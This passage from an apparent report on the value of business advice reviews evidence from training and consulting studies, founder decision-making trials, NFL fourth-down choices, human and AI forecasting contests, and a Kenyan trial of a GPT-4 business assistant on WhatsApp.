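Classroom training in basic business skills is cheaper still. Bruhn and colleagues reviewed several trials in 2012 and concluded that it improved bookkeeping and other practices in very small businesses but had little or no effect on their performance. McKenzie later pooled many such trials in *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (2021) and estimated that training raises sales by about 5 percent and profits by about 10 percent on average. These findings are compatible because the profits of tiny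 businesses vary so much that a trial with a few hundred of them will usually miss a 10 percent gain. Reviewers can easily mistake several inconclusive trials for proof that training does nothing.

McKenzie's figure is a useful benchmark for cheap, general advice such as training. A 10 percent gain is a modest sum for a market trader, but it is large compared with most of the effects in studies of big companies.

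### Finding strategy consultants in tax records

Large companies rarely disclose whom they hire for advice, and consultancies do not publish client lists. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, identified clients from Belgian value-added tax records. Every Belgian company liable for the tax must report its annual sales to each of its Belgian business customers. The researchers used the reports for 2002 to 2023 to find all sales by the ten largest specialist strategy and management consultancies. They excluded Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose invoices mix strategy advice with auditing and tax work.

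The clients were mostly large, with a median of about 90 full-time staff, compared with between two and three for non-clients. They also tended to have high revenue per worker. Among companies of all kinds, though, those with either very low or very high total factor productivity were the most likely to hire consultants, and the same was true of profit margins. Some companies seem to buy advice because they are in trouble, and others because they are doing well and can afford it.

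More than 70 percent of engagements ended within a year, and a typical client spent €240,000 to €330,000 in a year, about 1 percent of its payroll.

To estimate the effect of the advice, the researchers looked for sudden jumps in spending on consultants. They counted a company as starting a major engagement when its payments to the ten consultancies exceeded €50,000 and were at least three times their average over the previous three years. They found 313 such companies and could follow 296 of them from four years before the jump to four years after it. Spending on consultants rose by about €640,000 in the first year, or 3 percent of payroll.

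They then built a comparison group from companies that never hired any of the ten. For each sector and year, an algorithm weighted these companies so that their combined history ran parallel to the clients' before the engagement. If the clients' revenue per worker had been growing by 2 percent a year, for example, the weighted group's would have been growing by 2 percent too. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of consulting.

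### Small gains that mostly went to wages

| Outcome over the five years from the start of the engagement | Estimated effect | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% | 0 to 7% |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% | 1 to 11% |
| Average wage | +2.7% | 1.5 to 4% |
| Number of employees | −2.4% | −7 to 2% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.6% | −2 to 3% |
| Profit margin | −0.7 points | −1.7 to 0.3 points |

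Value added (revenue minus the cost of purchased goods and services) grew slightly while employment shrank slightly, so value added per worker rose. The gain increased over the five years although the consultants had usually left after one, which fits the idea that they made lasting changes to how the company worked. The number of establishments did not fall, and dismissals rose only a little.

Bijnens and colleagues found no sign that, on average, consultants help owners and managers take money from workers, which some critics say is their main effect. Wages rose at the client companies, and labor's share of income held steady. But if the whole rise in wages came from sharing the gains, workers would have received about three-quarters of them, and earlier research suggests that a company usually passes on about a tenth. A more likely explanation is that better-paid people came to make up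 more of the workforce, which would also raise output per worker even if nobody made a better decision.

Total factor productivity, which matters more for the value of advice because it accounts for changes in the other inputs a company uses, barely moved. In Hungary, productivity rose by 3 percent when a better chief executive took over, a figure at the top of the Belgian range. The profit margin did not improve either. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that higher wages may have absorbed the gains, and they decline to calculate a return on the fees.

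Before publishing these results, they asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants to predict them. On average, both groups correctly predicted the direction of most effects. The consultants overestimated the gains in revenue and total factor productivity, while the academics overestimated dismissals and underestimated wage increases. The two groups disagreed most about motives. Forty-five percent of the academics, compared with 10 percent of the consultants, agreed that clients usually bring consultants in to cut costs and shift income from workers to managers and shareholders.

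### Whose decision was it?

The comparison companies have histories similar to the clients', but their plans may differ. As with the hiring of chief executives, a board may already have decided on a restructuring when the consultants arrive, and the estimated effect of consulting would then include the effect of the restructuring. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably mix the effect of consulting with the effect of such timing.

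Clients may even hire consultants to support a decision they have already made. Sixty-four percent of the academics and 52 percent of the consultants agreed that consultants mainly help to push through choices that managers want to make anyway, by reducing resistance and lending them authority. One consultant said that the recommendations are often ideas that somebody on the staff has already had, and that the consultant's contribution is to present them coherently to the decision makers. That can be valuable, since an idea has to reach the board to improve anything, but it is a different service from devising a better strategy.

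Another problem biases the estimates in the opposite direction. The comparison companies had never hired any of the ten consultancies, but they could have bought similar advice from Deloitte or a smaller firm, or employed their own strategists. To the extent that they did, the study understates the benefit of getting advice over getting none.

The study also has little power to detect modest benefits. It could estimate total factor productivity only to within about 2.5 points either way. The researchers would have needed nearly 4,000 major engagements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain by the same method, and Belgium had 313 in the whole period. For the median client, a 1 percent gain in value added would be worth about €95,000 a year.

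### Consultants in English hospitals

The evidence from public hospitals is less encouraging. *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those that spent more on consultants were less efficient.

Hospitals in difficulty have more reason to call in consultants, so the link need not mean that consultants made things worse. Belgian companies with poor productivity were also more likely than average ones to hire them. The study is still evidence against the claim that consulting reliably makes hospitals more efficient, because a large benefit should have been visible anyway. Janke and colleagues found that government targets and doctors tightly constrain English hospital chief executives, which limits what consultants advising them can achieve.

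### Help with execution and advice on strategy

The most successful consulting in these studies differed from ordinary strategy consulting in several ways at once.

| | Indian mills | Mexican small firms | Belgian clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clients came to get help | By lot, free | By lot among applicants, subsidized | Bought it at full price |
| What they got | 75 days per plant, mostly help with execution | Four hours a week for a year, advice and help | Projects of mostly under a year, including strategy, reorganization and cost cutting |
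| Market cost | About $1,500 per employee | About $850 per employee | About 3% of payroll in the first year |
| Effect | Total factor productivity up 17% | About 50% more employees after five years | Value added per worker up 3.6%, total factor productivity roughly unchanged |

The Indian consultants knew that recording defects and maintaining looms would help a mill that did neither, because factories elsewhere had done both for decades. Their recommendations were almost certain to beat what the owners were doing, and the hard part was getting the owners to accept them and the staff to keep them up. A strategy consultant who recommends a new market has no such proven practices to draw on and has to predict whether the move will succeed. Staying for months helps the client carry out the decision, but the decision may still be wrong.

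Badly run companies also have more to gain. In Belgium, revenue and output per worker improved more for clients that had been smaller, less productive or less profitable before the engagement. Among the largest clients, revenue may have fallen. Companies tend to recover from a bad year anyway, which could explain part of this pattern, but Bijnens and colleagues found very similar figures when they sorted the clients by their results four years before the engagement instead of one. They cautiously suggest that the easy improvements available in India and Mexico are no longer available to most large companies in a country like Belgium.

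The companies that could gain the most from consulting therefore often don't buy it. Small Belgian companies almost never hired the large consultancies. In Mexico, owners turned down help offered at a tenth to a third of its price, and in India, directors doubted recommendations that would have paid for themselves within a year. Lower prices would remove one of these obstacles, but they would not give a mill owner a reason to believe the advice or keep a new plant manager from dropping it.

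## Trials that teach founders to decide more rigorously

Researchers around Bocconi University in Milan have run trials in which two groups of founders take the same business course, but only one group learns a method for using the material to make decisions. The method resembles the structured strategy-making that Yang and colleagues found among some Harvard-trained executives, but in these trials the researchers choose at random who learns it. The trials come closest to changing decision quality alone, though only in very small firms. Consultants change several things at once, because they diagnose problems, recommend remedies and often help with the work.

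### The method

Both groups learn to describe their business on a one-page chart covering customers, costs, revenue and so on. They also learn to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which show different versions of an offer to different customers. The comparison group uses these tools however it likes. The method group learns to use them in a fixed order. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, illustrate the steps with a founder who plans a digital platform for Milan's laundries:

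1. State a theory of why the idea should work. The founder thinks that laundries close before many professionals finish work, that this bothers couples with two careers most, and that they would pay more for longer hours.
2. Turn each belief into a prediction that could prove false, such as that two-career families want longer hours.
3. Set a threshold, for example that at least half of these families want longer hours, and only then collect the evidence.
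4. Compare the result with the threshold, and keep, revise or drop that part of the theory. The founder might learn that families like longer hours but prefer late home delivery to a collection point.

The order matters because a founder who has already seen that 35 percent of families want longer hours can easily decide that 35 percent is encouraging.

*The science of navigating business uncertainty*, from the business school SDA Bocconi, describes a founder who planned a service for renting products from other people. He and his partners interviewed about 25 people to find out whether anyone wanted it, but realized after the first five interviews that it would not work. Their company, Osense, now advises businesses on sustainability.

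Each instructor taught both a method class and a comparison class, so a gifted teacher could not benefit only one group. Research assistants phoned the founders about once a month and scored, from 0 to 5, how closely their decisions followed the method. The training raised this score by 0.32 points on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the trials measure the effect of a fairly small change in how people decide.

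### From 116 start-ups to 759 firms

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, which followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. The start-ups taught the scientific approach performed better and changed direction more often than the control group, and were no more likely to drop out. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) adds three more trials and analyzes all four together. The trials followed the Italian firms for up to 16 months and the London firms for nine.

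| Trial | Firms | Effect on share of founders dropping their idea | Effect on number of radical changes of direction | Effect on average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 (the first trial) | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
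| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

Two of the early findings changed in the larger sample. The method made founders more likely to drop their idea. About 39 percent of the method group did so, compared with 29 percent of the comparison group. The method group also dropped their ideas almost three weeks earlier on average. The first trial was too small to detect this.

The extra changes of direction did not reappear in the later trials. Camuffo and colleagues count a change of direction as radical if the firm substantially alters what it offers or whom it serves. Across all four trials, the method raised the share of firms that made exactly one radical change by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the share that made more than two by 3.7 points. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether it raised or lowered the shares that made none or exactly two.

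To explain the pattern, Camuffo and colleagues propose that founders commit to an idea if its chance of success seems to exceed some threshold. Otherwise they switch to another idea that seems likely to pass, or quit if there is none. The method may raise the threshold by making founders more aware of how their theory could be wrong, which would lead more of them to quit. It may also help them rank their ideas from the start, so that they try the best alternative early and have less reason to keep switching. The researchers developed this explanation after seeing the results, so these trials do not test it.

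### Revenue

Firms in the comparison group earned roughly €12,000 on average, and firms in the method group earned about €7,000 more, a gain of more than half. That estimate is very uncertain. The estimated effect is positive in all four trials, but only the Turin result is statistically significant on its own.

Camuffo and colleagues calculate that, if the method had no effect, a revenue difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 in the combined sample. Their calculation allows for firms in the same class having similar results. But revenue varies widely between firms, with a standard deviation of €83,000. If the 759 firms are instead treated as independent, the standard error is about €6,000, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The revenue gain is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that founders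 drop ideas sooner.

The gain also seems to come from a minority of firms. SDA Bocconi reports that among the top quarter of firms by revenue, those in the method group earned €28,000 more than those in the comparison group. Spread across all firms, that is €7,000 each, which equals the whole average gain, so the other three-quarters seem to have gained almost nothing on average. The researchers sorted firms by revenue after the training, so the method may have helped firms that were already strong, or it may have helped a few ordinary ones become strong.

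### When stopping is a gain

Revenue is a poor measure of whether a founder was right to stop a project. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of bringing in €100,000 and would cost another €20,000 to pursue. Stopping lowers expected revenue by €10,000 but saves €20,000, so it leaves the founder €10,000 better off on average. Founders in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial spent about 11 hours a week on their projects, so stopping a year sooner would also free more than 500 hours.

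Coali and colleagues followed the 382 founders in those two trials for about five years. After 66 weeks, 45.3 percent of the method group and 31.8 percent of the comparison group had dropped their projects. By 2023 the order had reversed, with 75.8 percent of the method group and 81.8 percent of the comparison group having stopped. The later difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that most of the comparison founders who kept going longer eventually stopped anyway.

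The method group also lowered its estimates of what the projects were worth within the first eight weeks, while the comparison group's estimates barely changed until later. When the researchers asked in 2023 why projects had ended, 29 percent of the method group's answers mentioned a failed test of the idea or problems developing it, compared with 19 percent of the comparison group's.

Coali and colleagues found no sign that learning to doubt their ideas led founders to drop good ones. The projects that the method group dropped were no more likely to have raised outside money than those the comparison group dropped. Two start-up consultants, who did not know which group each founder was in, also gave the original pitches for the two sets of dropped projects similar scores.

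Neither check is strong. Going by the published percentages, only one dropped project in each group had raised any money, and a project that stops early has little time to raise it. The consultants' scores also barely distinguished projects that raised money from those that did not, so the consultants may not be good at spotting promising ideas.

Among projects that continued, 20.2 percent in the method group had raised outside money, compared with 9.9 percent in the comparison group. But the method group had already dropped more of its projects, so this difference is weak evidence of the method's effect on founders as a whole. Among all projects, the shares were about 12 and 7 percent, and that difference could be due to chance.

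The founders' later actions are more informative. By 2023, 18.9 percent of the method group's projects (36) had become launched ventures, compared with 12.5 percent (24) of the comparison group's. This difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for the founders' characteristics. The method group had also started more new projects since the training, 0.81 per founder compared with 0.48. Only 67 percent of the comparison group answered the 2023 interview, compared with 81 percent of the method group, which could bias this comparison in either direction.

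Among the launched ventures whose founders reported 2022 revenue, the average was about €720,000 in the method group and €415,000 in the comparison group. The median was lower in the method group, at €57,000 compared with €100,000, so again a few large successes account for its higher average.

In another Italian trial, described by Bocconi University, 308 founders learned to test theories, to think like designers, or neither. Those who learned to think like designers tended to persist through obstacles, while those who learned to test theories gave up sooner but had higher average revenue.

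### Firms that already have customers

The London trial was open to firms of any age with fewer than ten staff. An early analysis by Novelli and Spina (2021) found that the method raised revenue and productivity in firms already registered as companies, but also raised their costs. The final version, *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024), found no clear effect on the average firm's revenue, but large differences between firms.

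Before the course, each founder estimated the chance of making a radical change to the business. The average estimate was 44 percent, and for firms at that level the method was associated with revenue 13 percent lower than in the comparison group. For firms with an estimate of about 17 percent, it was associated with revenue 38 percent higher. On these figures, the method helped firms whose founders put the chance below about 37 percent.

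Novelli and Spina think that founders with a settled business used the method to improve the details, while the others used it to question everything and became less certain about their prospects. The trial lasted only nine months, so the results would miss any later benefit from that questioning. The researchers looked for explanations after seeing the pattern, and the threshold changed between versions of the study, so the 37 percent figure needs testing in new data.

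Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the trials, similarly concludes that firms that already had revenue of around $50,000 seem to gain, while the effect on new ventures' revenue is unclear. But even the more established firms were tiny. The average London firm was about three years old and had two people, so the London trial is weak evidence about companies with a board and several divisions.

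### Does an average help one firm?

Differences like those in London lead to a broader objection. Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger, in *Average Treatment Effects and Unique Strategies*, argue that strategy researchers have put too much effort into estimating averages. The usual study fits an equation of this form:

performance of firm *i* = α + β × strategy of firm *i* + chance

Here α is a baseline and β is the average effect of the strategy. A firm's leaders need to know βᵢ, the effect on their own firm. They may have only one chance to choose a strategy, and it has to fit everything else the firm does, so they cannot spread the risk over many attempts. The average is more useful to a government, whose policies apply to many people. If an extra year of education raises wages by 10 percent on average, a government can safely encourage education even though some students will end up worse off.

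Snyder and colleagues illustrate this with five firms. A strategy raises performance by 0.4 in three of them and lowers it by 0.1 in the other two, so the average effect is +0.2. With 500,000 firms in the same proportions, a researcher could estimate that average almost perfectly, but the strategy would still hurt 40 percent of the firms.

They find a similar split in data on European companies named after their founders. On average, such companies had a return on assets 2.4 percentage points higher in 2010, but the estimated effect was negative for about 39 percent of companies. Some of these negative estimates are probably noise, because estimating an effect for each company is much harder than estimating an average. The companies' recorded characteristics explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the estimates, so a founder could not easily predict whether the effect would be positive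 or negative for their company.

The average effect is still the best forecast for a firm that does not know which group it belongs to, though the objection is correct that a founder cannot use it to determine what will happen to one firm. In the five-firm example, the average gain is 0.2 if all five firms adopt the strategy. If each firm knew its own effect, only the three winners would adopt it, and the average gain across the five would be 0.24. Knowing each firm's effect would therefore add only 0.04.

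Adopting selectively would have a bigger advantage if the losses were larger. If the two losers lost 0.5 instead of 0.1, adopting blindly would gain only 0.04 on average, while adopting selectively would still gain 0.24. An advisor who could tell the winners from the losers would then be very valuable, and the benefit would appear in the average results of a trial that gave some firms access to that advisor.

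The founder trials teach everyone the same method, but each founder uses it to reach a different decision, so the average effect already includes how well the method suits each firm. Snyder and colleagues praise these trials because founders learn to build a theory of their own business rather than copy a strategy that works on average.

For anyone who offers the same advisor to thousands of firms, as for the government, the average effect is what matters. The average also limits how many clients can gain a lot. Suppose an advisor raises profit by 3 percent on average among equally profitable firms. Half of them could gain 20 percent only if the other half lost 14 percent on average. If no firm lost profit, at most 15 percent of them could gain 20 percent or more.

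This limit applies only to firms like those in the trial, and only while most of their rivals lack the advisor. A founder who wins customers from competitors by testing ideas more carefully would probably win fewer if those competitors had taken the same course.

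## How much better prediction can improve decisions

Founders and executives never find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In American football, researchers can calculate how much the better choice was worth and see what happened once rivals learned to make it.

### Kick or go for it

The team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and it earns four more if it succeeds. On fourth down it can kick, either at the goal for three points or far down the field so that the opponent has farther to go to score. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over the ball on the spot.

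The economist David Romer chose this decision to test the common assumption that competition forces firms to make the best choices. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used records of 732 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000. He concentrated on first quarters, when the score and the clock hardly affect what a team should do. His calculation had three steps:

1. **Value each position on the field.** A position is worth the points the team scores next, minus any the opponent scores, plus the value of the position that follows. Having the ball 15 yards from its own goal line is worth about zero to a team, and every further 18 yards add roughly a point.
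2. **Value kicking.** Romer averaged the results of 2,560 kicks from different parts of the field.
3. **Value going for it.** Teams did this too rarely to give reliable averages, so he used third-down plays instead. Over most of the field, teams succeeded 64 percent of the time with one yard to go and 44 percent with five.

Suppose a team is two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain. It scores three points but hands the opponent the next kickoff, which leaves a net value of 2.4. A touchdown has a net value of 6.4, and a try from there succeeds about 45 percent of the time. A failed try is still worth about 1.5 points, because the opponent starts with its back to its own goal line. Going for it is therefore worth

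0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 3.7 points

That is 1.3 points more than kicking, and it raises the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Going for it would be better even if it succeeded only 18 percent of the time. Teams in Romer's sample faced this situation nine times and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, going for it was better on 1,068 fourth downs, but coaches kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Their rare attempts did not succeed unusually often, as they should have if coaches were making good use of what they know and averages leave out, such as the weather or an injured kicker. Other economists have questioned the use of third-down plays as a stand-in for fourth downs, but Romer found almost the same results in 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from all four quarters.

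These mistakes were clear and frequent, but they lowered each team's chance of winning only slightly. A team wrongly kicked about 0.66 times per first quarter and lost 0.35 points each time, which together lowered its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. Romer's rough estimate for a whole game is 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gain from wins and losses alone would require about 4,450 games, or nearly 280 seasons of one team. Almost every coach made the same mistakes, so they added nothing to the differences between coaches, and a variance share cannot detect them.

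The coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth of them were replaced each year, so they had strong reason to get this right. Yet in 2006 Michael Lewis, the author of *Moneyball*, wrote for ESPN that people in football, like those in baseball before them, found it easier to resist the idea than to rethink their old ones. Teams did eventually go for it more often, from about 500 times a season in the mid-2010s to almost 800 times in 2021.

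The first teams to change could gain up to the 2 points Romer estimated. The league as a whole gained no wins, because one team's extra win is another team's loss. Going for it remains the better choice even when everyone does it. Romer expects that if both teams play this way, having the ball becomes more valuable and kicking it away does more harm. A coach would then have to stop kicking just to keep up with other teams. Business is less strictly a contest, since a company that cuts waste saves money even if its rivals do too, though competition may then force it to pass much of the saving on to customers.

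### How far ahead forecasters can see

Romer could work out the odds from thousands of similar plays. A company deciding whether to enter a market usually has few comparable cases, so someone has to estimate the odds using judgment.

Unaided experts are poor forecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and the economy for years and reported in 2005 that they were barely better than random guessing. Tetlock then found a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, who were much better. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary forecasters predicted events 100 days away. But the experts in Tetlock's first study did about as well as chance when predicting five years ahead, and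 he knows of no evidence that anyone can predict political or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

Few forecasting tournaments have run long enough to test predictions over several years. In one that has, 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy, and subject experts did equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. With so few questions, a modest advantage for superforecasters could easily have gone undetected.

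EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study, which analyzed about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, over periods from hours to years. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, which means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Good calibration also isn't enough to guide a choice between options. A forecaster who gave every start-up the same average chance of survival would be well calibrated but couldn't help an investor decide which one to back.

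### AI against the best human forecasters

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, one of two regular contests that compare AI systems with skilled people. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. In October 2026 Harford reported that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialized AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models just over 61.

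In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

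The human scores in this comparison date from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered once, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new human round. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and that they did little of either for ForecastBench.

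Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these it shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 on these questions when they were given the price and 51.5 when they were not, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most AI systems in the contest therefore added nothing to the information already in the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

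The other contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the problem of old scores because ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each group's forecasts and compares the two. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
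|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Good Judgment's July reply cited the professionals' large lead in these contests, but that lead had almost disappeared by then.

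AI matched top human forecasters sooner than many expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen was right. But forecasting contests mostly cover events a few weeks or months away. The spring 2026 Metaculus questions, for example, all resolved between January and May. The results are weak evidence of how well AI can predict the effects of a strategic decision over several years, which is one reason to doubt that an AI chief executive would have much better foresight than a human one.

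Forecasters also do badly where the world is changing fastest. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it did so within months.

### Error that no skill removes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks involve a lot of error that no skill can remove, and that trained people already perform close to the best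 level possible.

Suppose an event really has a 70 percent chance of happening. Forecasting contests usually score the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an average squared error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60 percent scores 0.22 on average. Almost all of that error is due to chance, so even knowing the exact odds would improve the score only slightly.

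Prediction has a real limit, but it is hard to know where it lies. Superforecasters later did much better than the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, which could easily have been read as showing that experts were near the limit and the rest was luck. The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Someone who can read those results may be nearly certain about an election that looks like a toss-up to someone who can't. De Neufville, who works with the company that built the system, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

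The forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. The gap between them shrank by about 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but by only one point after that. This slowdown could mean that both are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, but two noisy seasons could look much the same if AI were about to pull ahead. AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. De Neufville treats such results as exhibitions rather than strict tests.

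Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has fared worse. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor's exact claim could survive, because giving to charity is not clearly acting against one's own interests. Their reason for it looks much weaker, though, since trained persuaders were evidently not close to the limit of persuasion. Greater persuasiveness would help an advisor get recommendations accepted, whether or not they were good.

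### When a better forecast is worth money

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose a company is considering a new market that would earn it $30 million if the move succeeds and lose it $20 million if the move fails. It should enter if the chance of success is above 40 percent, where the expected gain and loss are equal. Its staff put the chance at 60 percent, so it plans to enter. The table shows what the company would gain from better forecasts, all of them correct on average.

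| Forecast of success | Average squared error | What the company does | Expected profit | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.24 | Enters | $10 million | – |
| 70% or 50%, equally often | 0.23 | Enters either way | $10 million | Nothing |
| 90% or 30%, equally often | 0.15 | Enters only at 90% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Always certain and right | 0 | Enters only if it will succeed | $18 million | $8 million |

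The 70-or-50 forecast is more accurate than the staff's, but it is worthless to this company because both figures are above the 40 percent chance it needs to break even. If the company stood to gain $20 million or lose $30 million instead, it would need a 60 percent chance to break even, and the same forecast would be worth $2.5 million. Forecasts are most valuable when the decision is close and the stakes are high. They are worth less if leaders do not act on them. If the company in the table ignored half of the 30 percent warnings, the forecast would be worth only $1.25 million.

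Football coaches did not need better forecasts to make better fourth-down decisions. On fourth down two yards from the goal line, a coach who thought the chance of a touchdown was 25 percent, when it was really 45 percent, should still have gone for it. Some strategic mistakes are probably similar, such as keeping a division that everyone knows is losing money. To correct them, an advisor would have to persuade leaders to act on what they already know rather than improve their estimates.

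A company choosing between strategies also needs a different kind of forecast from those in the contests. De Neufville points out that a single probability is hard to act on, because decision-makers want to know why something is likely and what would change it. They also have to compare many alternatives, which is too slow and expensive with human forecasters but cheap with AI.

The company therefore needs to know what will happen if it enters the market and what will happen if it does not. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

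Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies often enter a market because they already have an advantage there, so high profits among entrants do not show that entering would help another company. An AI system could try to allow for this by forecasting every combination of the relevant factors and then changing only the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. No study has shown how well this approach works.

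The institute's researchers plan to measure how much accuracy AI loses when it moves from ordinary to causal questions. They plan to do this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander thinks that the loss may be about as large in both.

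## Trials and tests of AI as a business advisor

Forecasting contests measure how well AI predicts events. To find out whether businesses do better with AI advice, researchers have to give an AI advisor to some businesses at random and track what all of them earn. A team ran such a trial in Kenya in 2023. Others have since tested AI in start-ups, on written business plans and in small shops that the AI runs itself.

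### Business advice on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, recruited through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Most sold food, clothes or farm produce, and the average profit was about 20,000 shillings ($120) a month.

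The researchers gave 322 of these owners, chosen at random, an AI assistant based on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Owners sent it questions on WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to learn about the business, then offer three to five cheap, practical strategies and explain each one. Owners could reply with a number to read more about a strategy. The researchers warned them that the advice could be wrong and to think carefully about what to adopt.

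The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Owners rarely read such guides, and only one person in the study mentioned them when describing changes to the business. Giving both groups something should still make the comparison fairer, because people who have just received help may report better results out of politeness.

Some of the comparison group probably had AI advice too. In the trial's data, 36 percent of owners were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial began. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 percent had never used a generative AI tool, and the two figures cannot both be right. If the 36 percent figure is correct, the trial understates the benefit of AI advice over none.

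### A small average and a large split

The researchers surveyed the owners four times in the two months after the assistant became available, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. Owners with the assistant scored 0.05 standard deviations higher on average, with a likely range from −0.06 to 0.16. In the first version of the paper, Otis and colleagues convert the 0.05 into a gain of 3 to 4 percent in revenue and profit. By the same conversion, the range runs from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of more than 10 percent. The results are therefore consistent both with advice that didn't help and with advice that helped as much as business training, which McKenzie estimates raises profits by about 10 percent.

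Even a gain too small for the trial to detect could be worthwhile. Three percent of the owners' average profit is about $4 a month, and the assistant cost only a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most training programs.

The researchers had also registered a plan to compare owners who were above the median before the trial with those below it. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*, 2026), reports opposite effects in the two groups.

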